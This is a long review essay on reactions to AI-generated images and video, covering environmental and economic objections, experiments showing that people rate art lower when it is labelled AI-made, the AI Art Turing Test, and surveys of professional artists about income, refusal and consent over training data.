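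Commenters may be right that AI images and video harm the environment but badly wrong about how much. Luccioni and LaCroix warn that inaccurate figures keep circulating because reliable information about AI's environmental impact is scarce. They also attribute the current rush to build data centres mainly to large language models, which power chatbots, so images and video are probably responsible for only part of the damage. Environmental harm is also not everyone's main concern. In Mahinpei and colleagues' study, one Bluesky user said it mattered less to them than whether they could trust infrastructure that large corporations control.

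The complaint that generative AI concentrates wealth would remain even if the technology had no harmful side effects. Commenters in 2024 said that OpenAI was killing start-ups, and a Bluesky user interviewed in 2026 saw the benefits of generative AI ending up "in the hands of a few". In a survey by Anthropic, only 15 percent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Addressing the complaint about wealth would take measures such as competition law, shared ownership or taxes on profits, rather than a tax on pollution or spam.

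### Access and other benefits

People who name these costs often name benefits too, and the main one is access for those without skill or money. One commenter quoted by Zhou and colleagues thanked OpenAI for having "literally democratized cinema". Another replied that everyone could already be an artist and that some were just too lazy. The reply is more convincing for drawing, which takes cheap materials and a lot of practice, than for feature films, which also take actors, equipment and a crew. Hadi Mogavi and colleagues found Reddit users making the access argument for video on behalf of small teams that could not otherwise afford to build the worlds they imagined.

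For still pictures, the argument works better for people who need an image than for people who want to become artists. Respondents in the Finnish study suggested using image generators to make teaching materials, try out design ideas, and create a visual dictionary for people who have trouble with words. These users have little reason to care about the craft.

It is harder to judge whether generative AI helps people express themselves. A Mastodon user thought it could help people who had been afraid to post by "giving them [a] voice", but asked whether the voice would really be theirs. Several interviewees were happier with AI translation and AI-written image descriptions for blind users, which help people take part without speaking for them. People who depend on a company's product can also lose access to it. When OpenAI closed Sora, anyone who had relied on it to make films had to find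 another tool.

Most of these benefits go to the person using the tool, while most of the costs in the table fall on others. The side effects also include enjoyment for viewers, which 68 Reddit posts expressed.

### Whether "anti-AI" is one objection

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that much opposition to AI has no clear target. They say the word covers statistical methods, products, data centres and imagined future machines, and people switch between these meanings without noticing. At the protests they describe, signs showed killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics about chatbots' water use. The written answers Pew collected contain the same mixture. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a notable share of them mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

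Luccioni and LaCroix think that talking vaguely about AI, as if it were one powerful agent, does damage. It supports the story that companies tell investors. It also lets executives excuse the energy use of large generative models by promising that "AI" will help the climate, although the systems most useful to climate research are mostly small and not generative. They add that laws aimed at AI in general will miss their targets. Their paper is theoretical and relies on graffiti, protests and press reports, so it cannot show how many opponents are confused.

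Complaints about generated images mix objections that need different remedies. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces replies to someone who had made a children's book in a weekend with ChatGPT and Midjourney. Some called the art stolen, one pointed to illustrators who were already badly paid, and others said children deserved better books. Licensing the training pictures would address the complaint about stolen art, but the book could still be bad and illustrators could still be out of work.

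An objection can rest on several reasons and still be coherent. Someone can oppose fast fashion because of its wages, its waste and its quality, all of which have the same source. Objections to AI images and video similarly share a source. A few firms trained very large models on work they mostly had not paid for, then sold the output at a price that leaves out the harm to others. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* identifies another link between the objections. The artists in that study objected to the lack of consent, to disrespect for other people and to the separation of art from its makers. The researchers group these objections as "anti-relational", meaning that the tools damage the relationships through which people make and share art.

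If a free image generator ran on a home computer and had learned only from pictures whose makers had agreed and been paid, most of the complaints about consent, data centres and rich firms would disappear. The complaints about lost work and the volume of images would remain, and might get worse because the tool was free. A Mastodon user told Mahinpei and colleagues that lower energy use, or a fair way of getting consent and paying for training data, could change some of the user's opinions. Developers could meet these conditions one at a time.

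Other people object to the work because AI made it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* reports 35 posts that rejected content for this reason, including some about a generated picture whose message the posters liked. Better training data or cleaner electricity would not satisfy them. Their position is coherent too, but it leaves developers and legislators with far fewer ways to respond.

Neither position extends to AI as a whole, and Luccioni and LaCroix are right that people should name the system they mean. Many people hold mixed views. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with users of its chatbot, reports that the same person usually felt both hope and alarm. Because the sample excludes people who refuse to use the product, it probably understates outright opposition. One German respondent, quoted in Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, wanted AI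 to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher "so I can paint and write poetry".

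## How the belief that a machine made a work changes its rating

Some people object to a picture simply because AI made it. Label experiments measure how strong that reaction is, whereas Pew's question about a painting asked people to predict it.

### One experiment, step by step

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, report six such experiments. The first began with 14 pairs of pictures, each matching a lesser-known painting by an established artist, such as Andy Warhol or Paul Gauguin, with an AI-generated picture in the same artist's style. In a pilot study, 105 people guessed the origin of each picture on a scale from 1 (definitely human-made) to 6 (definitely AI-made). The average guess was 2.60 for the human pictures and 2.65 for the generated ones, so people could not tell them apart and took most of them for human work.

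For the experiment, the researchers recruited 143 US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped those who failed attention checks or recognised a picture, which left 119. Each participant saw all 28 pictures in random order. Within each pair, the researchers randomly labelled one picture human-made and the other AI-made, regardless of how they were actually made, so everyone saw 14 pictures under each label. Participants rated every picture from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including how colourful, complex, skilful and expensive it seemed and how much they liked it.

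Pictures with the AI label scored 0.18 points lower on average. The gap was widest for how expensive (0.45 points) and how skilful (0.30) the picture seemed, and was only 0.12 for liking. More than 70 percent of participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

The effect size is *d* = 0.51, even though the average gap was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, because *d* measures the gap relative to how much it varied between participants. Everyone rated pictures under both labels, so the researchers could calculate a gap for each person. They then divided the average gap by the standard deviation of those gaps, which was about 0.35 points. This is slightly different from a *d* that compares two separate groups. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.51 means that about 70 percent of participants gave lower ratings on average under the AI label.

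Horton and colleagues ran this experiment in 2017, years before the public had Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, so anger about unlicensed training data, lost commissions or crowded feeds can hardly explain the result. That anger may have increased the penalty since then.

### How large the penalty is and when it shrinks

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) used only AI-generated pictures. They took 30 from the website Artbreeder and randomly labelled each one as human-made or AI-made for each of 149 participants, who rated the pictures from 1 to 5. Pictures labelled as human-made again got higher ratings on every question. The published effect sizes run from 0.17 for liking to 0.61 for worth, but the researchers calculated them differently from Horton and colleagues. Dividing each published test statistic by the square root of the number of participants makes the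 effect sizes from the two experiments comparable.

| Quality rated | *d* in Horton and colleagues | *d* in Bellaiche and colleagues, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Beauty | not asked | 0.29 |
| Skill | 0.48 | not asked |
| Profundity | not asked | 0.63 |
| Price or worth | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The two experiments found similar effects on liking, and in both the label lowered the value people assigned to a picture more than their enjoyment of it. De Rooij (2025) later found a similar pattern in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, which pooled the published experiments. The penalties were small for how people perceive a work and how it makes them feel, but moderate for the meaning they find in it. The penalty also varied with the viewer's age, the style of art and the setting. De Rooij told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the bias seemed particularly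 strong in online studies and needed testing in galleries and museums.

In Horton and colleagues' fourth experiment, with 789 participants, people thought a painting was worth about a quarter less when it was labelled as AI-made. This is not necessarily a sign of prejudice, because someone who gives a lower price to a picture that a machine could remake in seconds may be right about the market.

Direct comparison makes the penalty bigger. When Horton and colleagues showed separate groups either only AI labels or no labels, the AI label still lowered ratings of skill and expense, but many of the other differences were no longer statistically significant. Comparison also raises ratings of human work. In their fifth experiment, a painting labelled human-made scored 5.14 for creativity after one labelled AI-made and 4.95 after another labelled human-made. A shopper comparing human and AI illustrations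 side by side may therefore judge an AI image differently from someone who sees one on its own in an article.

The penalty can also disappear when people spend money. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, asked 845 Americans how much they would pay to play a redesigned computer game instead of a plain one. People instructing an AI coding agent had designed some of the games, and an AI had designed the others on its own. Buyers who did not know which was which offered an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's designs than for the human-directed ones. Buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more, and the 0.8-cent gap could easily be chance. These offers are better evidence about behaviour than ratings of worth. But AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers were choosing between AI-assisted and fully AI-designed products, and people may want different things from a one-minute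 game than from a painting.

### Why people prefer human-made work

Researchers give four main explanations for the preference for human-made work: it seems to take more effort, it comes from a mind with intentions, it connects the viewer to a real maker, and valuing it protects the idea that creativity belongs to humans. These explanations are hard to separate because changing one word on a label changes all four beliefs at once.

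Of the possible explanations, effort is the easiest to measure. People often judge quality by how much work they think went into something, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. In Horton and colleagues' fourth experiment, people guessed that a painting had taken 36 hours when it was labelled human-made and 18 hours when it was labelled AI-made. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied apparent effort directly in *Will people embrace AI art?* They told 60 Chinese students about "SuperPainter", an invented AI that had taken four years to build and spent 30 to 40 minutes on each picture. The students rated its work as more creative, beautiful and delicate than an ordinary AI's, though still below human work. They did not like it significantly more than the ordinary AI's work. The story also made SuperPainter sound like a better and more expensive product, so effort may not have caused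 the higher ratings.

Evidence from fiction suggests that perceived effort alone does not determine how people rate a work. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short AI-written stories, credited to a human, an AI or nobody. Readers thought the "human" stories had taken 148 minutes to write and the "AI" ones 6, yet the average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a difference that could be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a penalty, since its margin of error runs from 0.24 points in the AI's favour to about 0.64 against it.

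The belief that art needs a mind with intentions would explain why an AI label lowers ratings of meaning more than ratings of beauty. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, tested a version of this idea with paintings that they had generated and screened so that viewers could not pick them out as AI-made. In their first experiment, 65 people saw paintings in pairs and rated those labelled AI-made 0.42 points lower out of 7. The second experiment split 126 students into two groups. One had to remember a four-digit number while seeing each painting for half a second, and then had 2.5 seconds to rate it. The other looked at each painting for at least five seconds and was told to think about its intended meaning. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.11 points in the first group and 0.45 in the second.

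This suggests that people mark a picture down when they look for meaning in it and think nobody put any there, rather than reacting to the label itself. However, the groups differed in time, distraction and instructions all at once. Telling people to look for an intended meaning draws their attention to what they think a machine lacks, so the instruction may have caused much of the gap.

Wang and colleagues' third experiment suggests that describing a painting can reduce the penalty. They showed 127 people 24 paintings, and gave about half of the people a description of roughly 30 words with each painting. The descriptions pointed out visible features and suggested what those features might evoke, without mentioning any maker. The penalty was 0.40 points without descriptions and 0.12 with them. The descriptions made the paintings more interesting but did not reliably make them more pleasant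 at first sight, which matches older research on human art. According to *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, background information helps non-experts understand a work and take an interest in it more than it makes the work pleasant.

A text that never mentions a maker closed most of the gap, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the explanation based on intentions, that people can enjoy a picture only if they believe someone meant something by it. Perhaps viewers mainly want something to think about, and they usually expect a human artist to have provided it. Wang and colleagues did not measure what people believed about intentions, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

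Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits both accounts. They asked 102 students to rate ideas for using materials such as resin, and labels crediting the ideas to AI or to people made no significant difference to how novel or useful the students found them. People don't expect a use for resin to express a feeling. They can also judge for themselves whether it is practical, so they have less need to rely on the label.

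People may also value a work as a link to the particular person who made it. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred paintings labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries. A forger has intentions and may work as hard as the artist, so differences in effort or intention don't easily explain that preference. It is harder to show that a missing personal link also lowers ratings of work labelled as AI-made. In Horton and colleagues' last experiment, 527 people rated paintings labelled as joint work by an artist and an AI lower than those labelled human-made and higher than those labelled AI-made. But a joint work also involves more human effort and intention than an AI's, so explanations based on either would predict the same order. A better test would keep the software the same and vary whether the person who used it had a personal reason for making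 the picture.

The idea that people are protecting human distinctiveness comes from *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023). Across four experiments with 1,708 participants, the AI label made the same work seem less creative and less awe-inspiring. According to PsyPost's report on the research (2023), the whole gap in the third experiment came from participants who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human. But that is also a belief about what machines can do, so someone who holds it will see less creativity in an AI's painting even without feeling threatened.

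Zhang and colleagues tried to make people feel threatened by AI. They asked 120 students to choose between pairs of paintings for an illustration company. In each pair, one painting was labelled as the work of the company's employees and the other as AI-made. Half the students read that the AI would lighten the artists' workload, and half that the company would cut artists' jobs if the AI did well. The second group chose the AI's paintings much less often, which the researchers interpret as a response to threat. Sympathy for the artists explains the result at least as well, because students in that group who chose the AI's painting were helping to put an illustrator out of work.

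The evidence for meaning is therefore stronger than the evidence for effort or threat, though nobody has separated a wish for meaning from a wish for a human maker. The causes may also differ between people. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller penalty among students who were more positive about AI. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-generated. But Horton and colleagues found that attitudes to AI made little difference.

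### When nobody labels the picture

Most people see pictures online without a reliable label and decide for themselves whether a human or an AI made them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines how book buyers voice similar suspicions in their reviews. The largest test of how people judge unlabelled pictures is the AI Art Turing Test, which the blogger Scott Alexander posted in late 2024. It asked readers whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, 24 of them human and 26 generated, ranging from Renaissance painting to digital art.

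Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. Scott Alexander made the test harder by leaving out generated pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and most of those in the glossy style that people associate with DALL-E. He warned respondents not to rely on style, but they still took most Impressionist paintings for human work and most digital art for AI. The picture they most often chose as their favourite was "Riverside Cafe", an AI-made Impressionist scene.

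Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of all 11,123 respondents, focusing on the 9,152 who had named a favourite picture and judged whether a human made it. These respondents called their favourite human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while people who had chosen something else called the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. A gap of 22.1 points remained after the researchers adjusted for some respondents saying "human" more often than others and some pictures looking more human to everyone.

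The link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it held for all 50 pictures. It was nearly the same size for AI-made favourites as for human ones, so people were not simply recognising good human paintings. It appeared even for pictures that fooled few people. Among fans of "Ancient Gate", an AI-made picture of a ruin, 22 percent thought it was human work, against 9 percent of everyone else. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, had found a similar pattern among 201 people who saw unlabelled pictures. Participants rated the AI-made pictures higher on average (59 out of 100, against 47 for the human ones), yet they liked a picture less the more strongly they suspected that AI had made it.

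### What an AI-made favourite says about sincere dislike

The test also asked respondents to rate AI art from 1 to 5 "on an artistic level", leaving aside questions such as plagiarism. Among the most hostile group, 47 percent chose an AI-made picture as their favourite. Because 52 percent of the pictures were AI-made, random choice would have produced slightly more, so the group leaned a little towards human work. Alexander's conclusion that many people who thought they hated AI art preferred it overstates this result.

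Combining Chen and colleagues' figures for each group's choices with those for its beliefs shows more clearly what the hostile respondents were doing.

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made, but respondent thought it human (%) | Favourite was AI-made, and respondent thought so (%) | Favourite was human-made (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 37 | 10 | 53 |
| 2 | 41 | 12 | 47 |
| 3 | 38 | 17 | 45 |
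| 4 | 39 | 21 | 40 |
| 5 (most positive) | 34 | 26 | 40 |

About one in ten of the most hostile respondents chose a picture that they correctly believed was AI-made, compared with about one in four of the most positive. Most of the hostile respondents who loved an AI-made picture thought it was human work, so their choice does not show that their dislike was insincere. People can sincerely care where something came from even if they cannot tell by looking, as people who buy free-range eggs do.

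The result does count against the separate claim that generated pictures are always ugly or lifeless, because people who said so would then have avoided them more successfully. Being able to tell the two kinds apart does not necessarily lead people to prefer the human ones. In *Judging AI-generated paintings* (2026), viewers shown unlabelled pairs identified the AI-made paintings more often than chance and still preferred them.

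Some of the hostility probably does come from being better at spotting AI pictures. The most hostile group scored about 64 percent on the test, professional artists 66 percent, and professional artists who hated AI art 68 percent. Before the test went public, an artist friend of Alexander's picked out AI pictures that Alexander had thought were well hidden. The friend complained that the ornaments on "Ancient Gate" didn't look like anything and that its details followed no logic. People who notice such things may find generated pictures more tiresome than most viewers do.

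Other people may dislike the AI pictures they usually see, which nobody has picked by hand. Alexander acknowledges this possibility, and because he selected the images, his test is a poor guide to what fills an ordinary feed. The test may also be a poor guide to art. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz relays the writer Max Read's objection that it measures reactions to image files without any context. Someone who values paintings partly for their history and physical presence had little basis for judging them. The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take part, and they were probably more interested in AI than most people.

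### Whether liking causes the belief

A respondent who loves "Riverside Cafe" and says a human painted it may have enjoyed it more because they believed a human made it. Or they may have enjoyed it first and concluded that only a human could have made something so good, which Chen and colleagues call the "beauty-is-human" inference. The answers would be the same in both cases, so adding respondents would not distinguish them.

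Label experiments show that believing a machine made a work can change how much people like it. This also seems to happen without labels. The link between favourites and human authorship was stronger among people who disliked AI art (24.8 points for the most hostile and 16.6 for the most positive), as one would expect if people mark down pictures they suspect are AI-made. Respondents also named their favourite after judging whether each of the 50 pictures was made by a human or AI, so they could have chosen from those they had already decided were human.

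Other evidence suggests that liking changes belief. The link between the two remained fairly strong among the most enthusiastic respondents, who had less reason to mark anything down. Some people explained that a picture must be human because it had a "gorgeous composition" or "artistic vision". Comments citing such qualities were rare, but 80 percent of them accompanied a verdict of "human".

Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before saying whether a person or a machine wrote it. Half the poems were by ChatGPT and half by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. Each extra point for quality on a 7-point scale was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance that the reader would call the poem human. Readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher, at 5.30 against 4.18, and called them human more often. Asking for the rating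 first doesn't prove that it shaped the judgement of authorship, because a reader may suspect a machine from the second line and rate the poem accordingly.

For the poems, the two effects would be hard to tell apart by size. Poems that a reader believed a person wrote scored 0.89 points higher than poems the same reader attributed to AI. Among 466 other people whom the researchers told who wrote the poems, the human label raised scores by 0.81 points. That label also named a famous poet, so the poet's reputation may account for part of the increase.

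Another possibility is that a viewer senses a purpose in a picture, rightly or wrongly, and both likes it and credits it to a human for that reason. People may also want their answers to be consistent, and so avoid saying that they love a picture they have just called AI-made.

To test whether liking a picture makes people believe a human made it, researchers would have to change how much people enjoy the picture without changing the picture or its label. Chen and colleagues suggest using pleasure from an unrelated source. Viewers might, for example, hear cheerful music while they look, and half of them would get a reminder that the music could be affecting their mood. The reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and judging it human-made if people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, but it should make little difference if the belief comes first.

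## What working artists report

In label experiments, audiences rate a picture only slightly lower when they believe AI made it. Artists who sell pictures object far more strongly. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents had to describe themselves as professional visual artists or have earned some income from visual art. They included illustrators, graphic designers, 3D artists and tattoo artists, and three-quarters made their living mainly from art.

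Anyone can claim to be an artist online, so the researchers asked people they recruited through social media for evidence, such as a portfolio, and sent a personal survey link only to those who passed. This group made up 343 of the 378 respondents. The other 35 came through flyers at a convention for professional artists or through artists the researchers trusted, and were not checked further. The researchers did not pay respondents.

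| Answer | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|
| Dislike generative AI | 99 |
| Strongly dislike it | 92 |
| Never use image generators | 88 |
| Never use any generative AI in their work | 85 |
| Believe they compete with generative AI | 80 |
| Say it has reduced their opportunities for income | 90 |
| Say it has made their job or clientele less secure | 75 |
| Say it has lowered their income | 54 |

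Artists' answers about money varied more than their answers about feelings. While 90 percent saw fewer opportunities, 43 percent reported no effect on their income, perhaps because they had replaced lost commissions or were judging the market by what colleagues told them. The answers also reflect what artists believe caused these changes, and illustrators rarely learn why a client stopped hiring them.

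### How artists refuse, and who presses them

Artists who refuse generative AI have to keep working to avoid it. Forty-five percent of the respondents come across generated images in their work every day. One graphic designer had stopped updating Photoshop and kept having to switch off new features in other software. An illustrator gave up Adobe's programs, fearing that the company would train models on clients' work. A 3D artist who never generates images still has to start from generated pictures that clients send. Some respondents had tried the tools and stopped because the results were unusable or because they learned, as one early tester of Midjourney did, that the developers had used art without permission.

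Some artists also withhold their work. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* reports interviews with 15 queer artists in spring 2024. One had stopped posting art online and showed it only in person. Another had seen fan fiction writers put notices at the top of their stories asking companies not to use them for training. Researchers have built software for the same purpose, such as Nightshade, which alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong things. Jiang and colleagues note, however, that little is known about how artists use such tools. Artists who keep their work offline may also lose clients, who can't find an unpublished portfolio.

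About a third of Jiang and colleagues' respondents said their superiors or clients encouraged generative AI, a third reported being discouraged from using it, and the rest reported neither. Discouragement came mostly from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, confidentiality, quality and reputation. A scientific illustrator said that being caught with AI art was "a death sentence as an illustrator in any serious field", because art directors would blacklist the artist. Another illustrator's publishing clients enforced a ban, while advertisers were less strict. Many conventions also ban generated work from the areas where artists sell.

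Encouragement to use AI came mostly from employers, who expected faster work. One respondent's former boss had said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", although every department that tried it had reported mixed results. An art director thought only the chief executive and the staff directly below liked it. Employers may have been more encouraging than clients because an employer who pays a salary gets more pictures for the same money when artists work faster, while a client paying a fixed fee for a picture gains little.

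One of the queer artists predicted in 2024 that managers would cut a week's deadline to two days once staff had AI tools. In Jiang and colleagues' later survey, 33 percent of respondents had seen deadlines shorten, though 65 percent had seen no change. Fifty-seven percent said generative AI had weakened their own negotiating power, while 6 percent said it had strengthened it.

### Why an earlier survey found mixed views

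Jiang and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents all professional artists. Most respondents lived in the United States, Canada or Europe, the questionnaire was in English, and the researchers recruited largely through the first author's social network. The invitation described a study of effects on the workplace, which they think may have attracted people with strong, negative views. Two-thirds of respondents were LGBTQ+ and a quarter were disabled. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* cites a US survey in which transgender, non-binary and disabled people were more negative about AI than others.

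Despite these limits, Luccioni and LaCroix cite the 99 percent figure as evidence of a "massive rejection of the technology as a whole by the artistic community". The figure is good evidence that many established professionals refuse generative AI, but it can't show what share of all artists they make up.

An earlier survey found much more division. Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, surveyed 459 artists in 2023. Sixty-two percent agreed that AI models were a threat to art workers, 45 percent agreed that AI art models were a positive development in art, and 22 percent agreed with both statements. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* reanalyses the answers of the 252 respondents who were practising artists in the United States and reports nearly the same percentages (61, 46 and 22). Only 104 of the 252 saw AI as purely a threat or purely a benefit.

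| | Lovato and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March to September 2023 | October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Who could answer | Adults who identified as artists or worked in a related field | Professional visual artists, or people with income from visual art |
| Recruitment | Social media, local flyers and emails, then a commercial panel for about half | Convention, personal contacts and social media, mostly with a portfolio check |
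| Professional artists | 44% | Nearly all, and 75% lived mainly off art |
| Experience of AI | 48% had used it to make art | 12% used image generators in their work |
| Opinion asked for | Whether AI art models are a threat, and whether they are a positive development | How much the artist likes or dislikes generative AI |

Lovato and colleagues' figures suggest that the larger share of professionals in the later survey does not explain the difference between the surveys. Their professional artists were slightly less hostile to AI than the others. Among the professionals, 48 percent saw it as a positive development and 59 percent as a threat, compared with 43 and 66 percent of the others.

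Opinion varies much more with experience of the tools. Of those who had used AI to make art, 64 percent called it a positive development, against 27 percent of those who had not. If only 12 percent of Lovato and colleagues' sample had used it, and users and non-users had kept their opinions, about 31 percent of the whole sample would have called it positive. That is well below 45 percent but far above the 1 percent or fewer of Jiang and colleagues' respondents who liked generative AI. Experience may not be the cause of the difference, since people who already like the idea are more likely to try it.

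Recruitment probably explains a good deal more. About half of the 2023 respondents came from a commercial panel, whose members answer surveys on many subjects. People who hear about an unpaid survey from other artists, send in a portfolio and complete a questionnaire are likely to care about the subject, and in late 2025 the artists who cared most were mostly angry.

Opinion also seems to have become more negative between the two surveys. In the Game Developers Conference's annual survey of people who work in games (GDC, 2026), the share who thought generative AI was bad for the industry rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026. The organisers revised the questions and widened the survey's reach in 2026, which may account for part of the last rise but not the one before it.

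Wording could explain some of the remaining gap. Someone can think image generators will enrich art as a field and still dislike them for threatening colleagues, as the 22 percent who agreed with both statements suggest. Lovato and colleagues also introduced the subject with a neutral description and a generated image of a cat in the style of Van Gogh, while Jiang and colleagues' respondents were already thinking about their jobs when they began.

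The interviews with queer artists suggest that the make-up of the later sample was not the deciding factor. Recruiters asked for people with positive or negative attitudes to generative AI, and of the 15 who took part, nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. Fifteen people are too few to settle the question, and only one of them made a living mainly from art. Recruitment and date are still the most likely main causes, but both changed at once, so their effects can't be separated using the published figures.

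### Game developers, photographers, illustrators and writers

Opinions of generative AI in the games industry vary by occupation. In GDC's 2026 survey of more than 2,300 people, 64 percent of those in visual and technical art thought it was having a negative effect on the industry, compared with 59 percent of programmers. Only 7 percent of all respondents thought the effect was positive, but 19 percent of executives and people in business operations did.

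Thirty-six percent of them used generative AI in their jobs anyway, including 30 percent of those at game studios and 58 percent of those at publishers, marketing firms and support companies. Most of this use has little to do with making art, since 81 percent of users did research or brainstorming with it and 47 percent wrote emails or did other daily tasks. A Ukrainian developer quoted by Wccftech called AI theft and added, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." Another respondent, quoted by TechSpot, would rather leave the industry than use it.

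Surveys by professional associations in Britain report heavy losses of work, but their figures need careful reading. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members answered the association's survey, and 58 percent of them said they had lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work had more reason to reply. If none of the other 2,400 had lost any, the share among all members would be about 12 percent.

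The association's account of income is also confusing. The press release for the Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) describes members' income as "down by 142%", which can't be right for ordinary earnings and may refer to growth in reported losses. PetaPixel's article on the same survey reports that respondents' income rose by 10 percent over the year. The survey is more informative about behaviour. Members had 46 percent fewer photographs publicly visible on their websites, which the association attributes to fear of scraping, the automated copying of pictures from the web.

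*Brave New World?* is a joint report by five creators' organisations, written to win a change in the law. According to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026), its main claims include that a third of illustrators have lost commissions to AI and that musicians report incomes falling by half. The Stage notes that the surveys behind the report date from 2023 to 2025. The illustrators' figure is much lower than those from Jiang and colleagues, possibly because the later survey attracted the worst affected or because conditions had worsened since.

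Illustrators' own accounts show how hard it is to isolate the effect of AI. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, one illustrator says a book cover that paid about £450 fifteen years ago may now pay £350. After inflation, the fall is even larger. But image generators have been widely available for only four of those years. In the same article, the watercolour illustrator Willa Gebbie blames magazine closures and agencies losing contracts, and still expects to find clients who value craft.

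Writers are as pessimistic as visual artists, but chatbots threaten their income from other work as well as from their books. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* covers a 2025 survey of 258 published novelists. Thirty-nine percent said generative AI had already reduced their income, for example by taking the other work that supports their novels, and 85 percent expected it to lower their income in future.

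Performers, musicians and technicians appear less often in this research. CREAATIF, a British research project, ran workshops and surveys with 335 freelancers, including these groups, producers and translators. It reported major changes in the amount and quality of their work.

### Artists who use the tools willingly

Some artists have become much more favourable to generative AI. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, questioned 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021, and 13 remained by 2025. Their average approval of using generative AI in creative work, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, when generated pictures began to fill social media. One painter said that year that the pictures all looked "shallow, soulless". Average approval then rose to 8.1 in 2024 and was 7.6 in 2025.

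By the end, the professionals viewed the tools more favourably than the hobbyists did, at about 8 against 6, though that comparison is based on eight people. The painters' worry that AI would make art more uniform fell from 7.4 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2024. However, the importance they gave to clarifying copyright and authorship rose from 7.8 in 2021 to 9.6, so they had accepted the tools without dropping their objection about ownership.

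Meng and colleagues also describe "reluctant adoption", in which painters took up the tools because their peers had. So a score of 8 may partly reflect people accepting something they felt unable to avoid. Four painters left the study, and if they were the most hostile, their departure raised the average. Even so, the same painters changed their minds while opinion among game developers was becoming more negative, which suggests that attitudes depend heavily on what happens in a particular workplace and country.

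Other willing users have narrower purposes. A few of Jiang and colleagues' respondents used Adobe's tools to extend or fill in part of a picture, and others used chatbots for marketing keywords or meeting transcripts. Lovato and colleagues describe the artist Cosmo Wenman's collaboration with three blind researchers, who used Midjourney to create images. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* mentions the Rupublicans Project, which generates images of anti-LGBTQ+ politicians in drag and raises money for queer causes. The pictures' artificial look probably does such a project little harm and may help the joke.

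Adobe (2026) found that 41 percent of the creative professionals it studied belonged to a "pragmatic middle", open to AI but not fully convinced. Most of this group used AI at least weekly, and 86 percent said it had been positive for their work. Adobe sells these tools, and a group defined by its openness to AI was likely to speak well of it. In interviews for Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work*, some professionals described using AI more warily, checking their ideas against its output and starting again if it had produced the same one.

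### Consent, credit and payment

Artists' most common complaint about AI training is that nobody asked them. The queer artists called it "stealing", "scummy" and an "invasion of privacy". One compared it to the rules of fan art, where tracing another person's drawing without permission is taboo, but drawing over a template posted for that purpose is fine.

An option to withdraw one's work would not satisfy everyone. The artist who had stopped posting online pointed out that nobody can be certain that a company respects the choice. Pictures on a forgotten blog from 2013 might also be in the training data without the artist knowing. This helps to explain why 80 percent of Lovato and colleagues' respondents wanted developers to disclose in detail which pictures they train on. Without disclosure, an artist can't claim a fee or check whether a company has respected a refusal. According to *Brave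 New World?*, 99 percent of creators say companies scrape their work without permission. Many of them are probably right, but without disclosure few can have verified it. Among the novelists in the Cambridge survey, 59 percent said they knew that companies had trained AI on their work without permission or payment.

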